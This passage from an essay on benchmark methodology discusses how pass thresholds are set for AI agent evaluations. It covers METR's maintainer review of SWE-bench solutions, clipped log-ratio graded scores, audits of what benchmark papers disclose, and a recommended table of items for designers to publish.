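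In a safety test, underestimating the model is the more dangerous error, because somebody could build a better harness after its release. Developers can reduce the risk by testing with the strongest harness available, or by lowering the threshold to leave room for later improvements. Anthropic concluded that the model had saturated most of its automated tests in this area. Because those tests could no longer rule out the ability, the company relied mainly on a survey of its own staff. Crossing the thresholds had become a reason to look more closely, but it didn't settle whether the model had the ability.

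### Does a pass mean usable work?

A well-chosen threshold is still misleading if the score leaves out something users care about. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) tested this on SWE-bench Verified. Four active maintainers of three of the software projects in the benchmark reviewed 296 code changes written by AI agents and said whether they would accept them. They also reviewed 47 of the original human solutions, which the projects had already accepted. Nobody told them which changes came from people.

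The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human solutions, so METR divided each agent's acceptance rate by 0.68, which turned a rate of 34% into 50%. This is a normalised score with a baseline of 0 and an expert score of 0.68. The agents' acceptance rate was 24.2 percentage points below their pass rate on the automated tests after the adjustment, and 34.9 points below without it. These figures imply that agents passed the tests a little under 60% of the time and that maintainers would have accepted about 23% of their solutions, or 33% after the adjustment.

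The 68% pass rate is a reason to be cautious about using human review as a threshold. About a third of the solutions the projects had accepted failed a second review, so an agent's solution that fails might be just as good as those. The adjustment corrects for this on average, but only if maintainers wrongly reject good work by agents about as often as they reject good work by people.

Some of the rejected changes had poor style or ignored the project's conventions, which an agent could probably fix if a maintainer asked. Others broke different parts of the program or didn't solve the original problem. To see how much the maintainers' strictness mattered, METR also counted a solution as good enough if a maintainer judged it at least 80% of the way to acceptable. About 85% of the human solutions met that standard. The agents' adjusted scores were still only about half their scores on the automated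 tests, so strictness about small details doesn't explain the result.

The study doesn't show that agents can't produce acceptable work. They had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise their code after a review. The agents used five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025, and newer ones may do better. The maintainers also worked without the automatic checks that normally run on each change, though they knew that the agents' code had passed a set of tests. METR found weak evidence that acceptance was rising more slowly than test scores, but the difference was no longer statistically significant when the analysis included only models that were state of the art at release.

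For a benchmark of code speedups, raising α wouldn't solve this problem. A program that runs ten times as fast can still be impossible to maintain, and a stricter speed threshold might encourage agents to write such programs. The designer needs a separate condition for code quality, or at least a review of some passing solutions to find out how many of them people would use.

### Graded scores and their limits

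A designer can also keep the quantity and require a pass only for basic validity. Dong and colleagues propose this score for quantities such as running time:

score = *G* × min(3, max(0, log(*x*/*b*) / log(*e*/*b*)))

*G* is 1 if the solution passes a fixed check, such as producing the correct output, and 0 if it fails. The rest, called a clipped log-ratio, is the logarithmic version of the normalised score, limited to values between 0 and 3.

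Suppose the baseline program takes 100 seconds and the expert's takes 50. A correct program that takes 25 seconds scores 2, because it halves the baseline time twice, while the expert's program halves it once. A correct program that takes 12.5 seconds scores 3. One that takes 5 seconds would score 4.3, but the upper limit is 3. If its answers were wrong, it would score 0.

The exact upper limit doesn't seem to matter much. On ALE-Bench, only 4% of runs reached it, and lowering it from 3 to 2 or removing it barely affected how well the ranking agreed with human contest ratings.

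Dong and colleagues compared several ways of scoring the same runs by counting how many statistically distinct groups each one found among the ten best models. (SWE-fficiency had results for only seven models.)

| Benchmark | Official score | Pass/fail | Partial credit up to the reference | Graded score, limit of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| SWE-fficiency | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
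| AlgoTune | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| MLE-bench | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |

Whether credit below or above the threshold helps depends on where the agents' scores lie. On ALE-Bench, nearly half of the runs beat the median human, so partial credit below that level added nothing, while credit above it separated the leaders. On SWE-fficiency, most runs fell short of the expert, and partial credit for those runs gave the finest ranking.

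On MLE-bench, pass/fail scoring separated the top models more clearly than the graded score did. Dong and colleagues calculated an index that is near 0 when the top five models are clearly separated and near 1 when their differences are within the noise. It was 0.10 with medals and 0.73 with the graded score. They attribute this to the heavy tail of Kaggle metrics, which lets a few extreme results dominate the comparison. Turning each result into a medal or no medal removed most of that noise.

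SWE-fficiency's official score is continuous too, but it did worst of all because of how it is averaged. Combining different kinds of quantity has similar risks. When Dong and colleagues merged quality and cost into one number for the newer models on ALE-Bench, the ranking mostly reflected cost and correlated at −0.35 with human contest ratings. They recommend reporting cost separately.

Even a sensible average can hide differences that matter to users. An agent that scores 3 on one task and 0 on two others has the same average as an agent that matches the expert on all three, scoring 1 each time. A company that needs all three tasks done can use only the second agent. Pass rates at α = 1 would show the difference, since the first agent would pass 33% of the tasks and the second would pass 100%.

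Glass would probably have liked graded scores. He thought that people could reliably judge whether performance had improved, but not whether it was good enough in absolute terms, and he wanted schools to report changes instead of pass marks. He admitted that this only postponed the problem, because somebody still has to decide how much improvement is enough. A company considering an agent also has to decide what score is good enough, but publishing graded scores at least lets it choose a threshold for its own purposes.

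### What to publish

Readers can only do this if the designers publish enough information, and agent benchmarks often leave out even the basics. Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) began the audit in *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* after finding two reports whose SWE-bench Verified scores differed by about ten points for what seemed to be the same model. The reports used different harnesses, and the two researchers still couldn't tell which score to cite after an afternoon of reading.

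An audit published in May 2026 covered eight papers on agent benchmarks and four on older benchmarks of single questions or short programs. It scored each paper 0, 0.5 or 1 in five areas: the version of the benchmark, the harness, the model settings, the cost, and the reasons for failures. The agent papers averaged 0.38, and the papers on older benchmarks averaged 0.66. None of the eight agent papers reported the cost of running the models, and none identified the software environment fully enough for someone else to recreate it exactly.

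One person scored all twelve papers in a single pass, using only the abstract and public code for two of the agent papers because their full text didn't load properly. Some scores may be too low as a result. An agent run has many more details to report, so the difference between 0.38 and 0.66 doesn't mean that designers of agent benchmarks are more careless. The audit didn't cover pass thresholds and can't show how often designers explain them. But if a paper doesn't name the harness it used, a reader has little reason to expect a record of how α was chosen.

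For each task with a threshold between two anchors, designers should publish the items in this table. The entries are for the constructed bicycle-rental task.

| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Metric and scale | Accuracy, linear |
| Baseline score, *b* | 0.60, without the weather file; standard deviation 0.01 |
| Expert score, *e* | 0.80, with all files; standard deviation 0.01 |
| Seeds | Five for each anchor, numbered 1 to 5 |
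| Threshold fraction, α | 0.85, which gives a threshold of 0.77 |
| Reason for α | Two standard deviations above the expert's score without the weather file (0.75) |
| Exclusions and repairs | Task kept, because the gap of 0.20 exceeds the minimum of 0.11 for this α |
| Raw scores | One score for each of the agent's ten runs |
| Passes at other values of α | 10 of 10 at 0.5, 10 at 0.7, 3 at 0.85, 0 at 1 |
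| Dates | Anchors fixed 2 March, α fixed 9 March, first agent run 1 April |

The raw scores are the most valuable item to publish because readers can use them to recalculate the pass rate for a different α or a stronger expert solution. The scores should include failed and invalid runs, with the reason for each failure, because leaving those out raises the pass rate.

Publishing pass rates at several values of α saves most readers that work and shows how much a result depends on the official threshold. In the example, the agent's pass rate falls from 100% to 30% as α rises from 0.7 to 0.85. The agent forecasts very well, but it probably didn't use the weather file. A reader who saw only the 30% could easily conclude that its forecasts were poor.

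Benchmark designers should report exclusions for the whole benchmark as well as for each task. They should list every task they dropped and every baseline they repaired, along with the rule they followed. If they have agents' results for the dropped tasks, they should also report the pass rate with those tasks included, so that readers can check whether the exclusions favoured anyone.

The date a threshold was set shows whether the designers could have adjusted it to suit the results. This is a long-standing concern in examinations too. Nedelsky, who in 1954 devised the method of crossing out wrong answers, wanted instructors to agree on the strictness of the pass mark before they saw any students' scores. A date recorded afterwards is weak evidence, so it is better to put the thresholds in a public repository, or give them to an outside party, before the first agent runs. If the designers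 later find a mistake and change α, they should publish the old value, the new value and the pass rates under both.

Designers may have good reasons to keep the expert solution secret, since a model could learn it in training and reproduce it. They can still publish its score, how long the expert worked, which data and tools the expert had, and how much the score varied between runs. An outside evaluator can check the solution and confirm the score.
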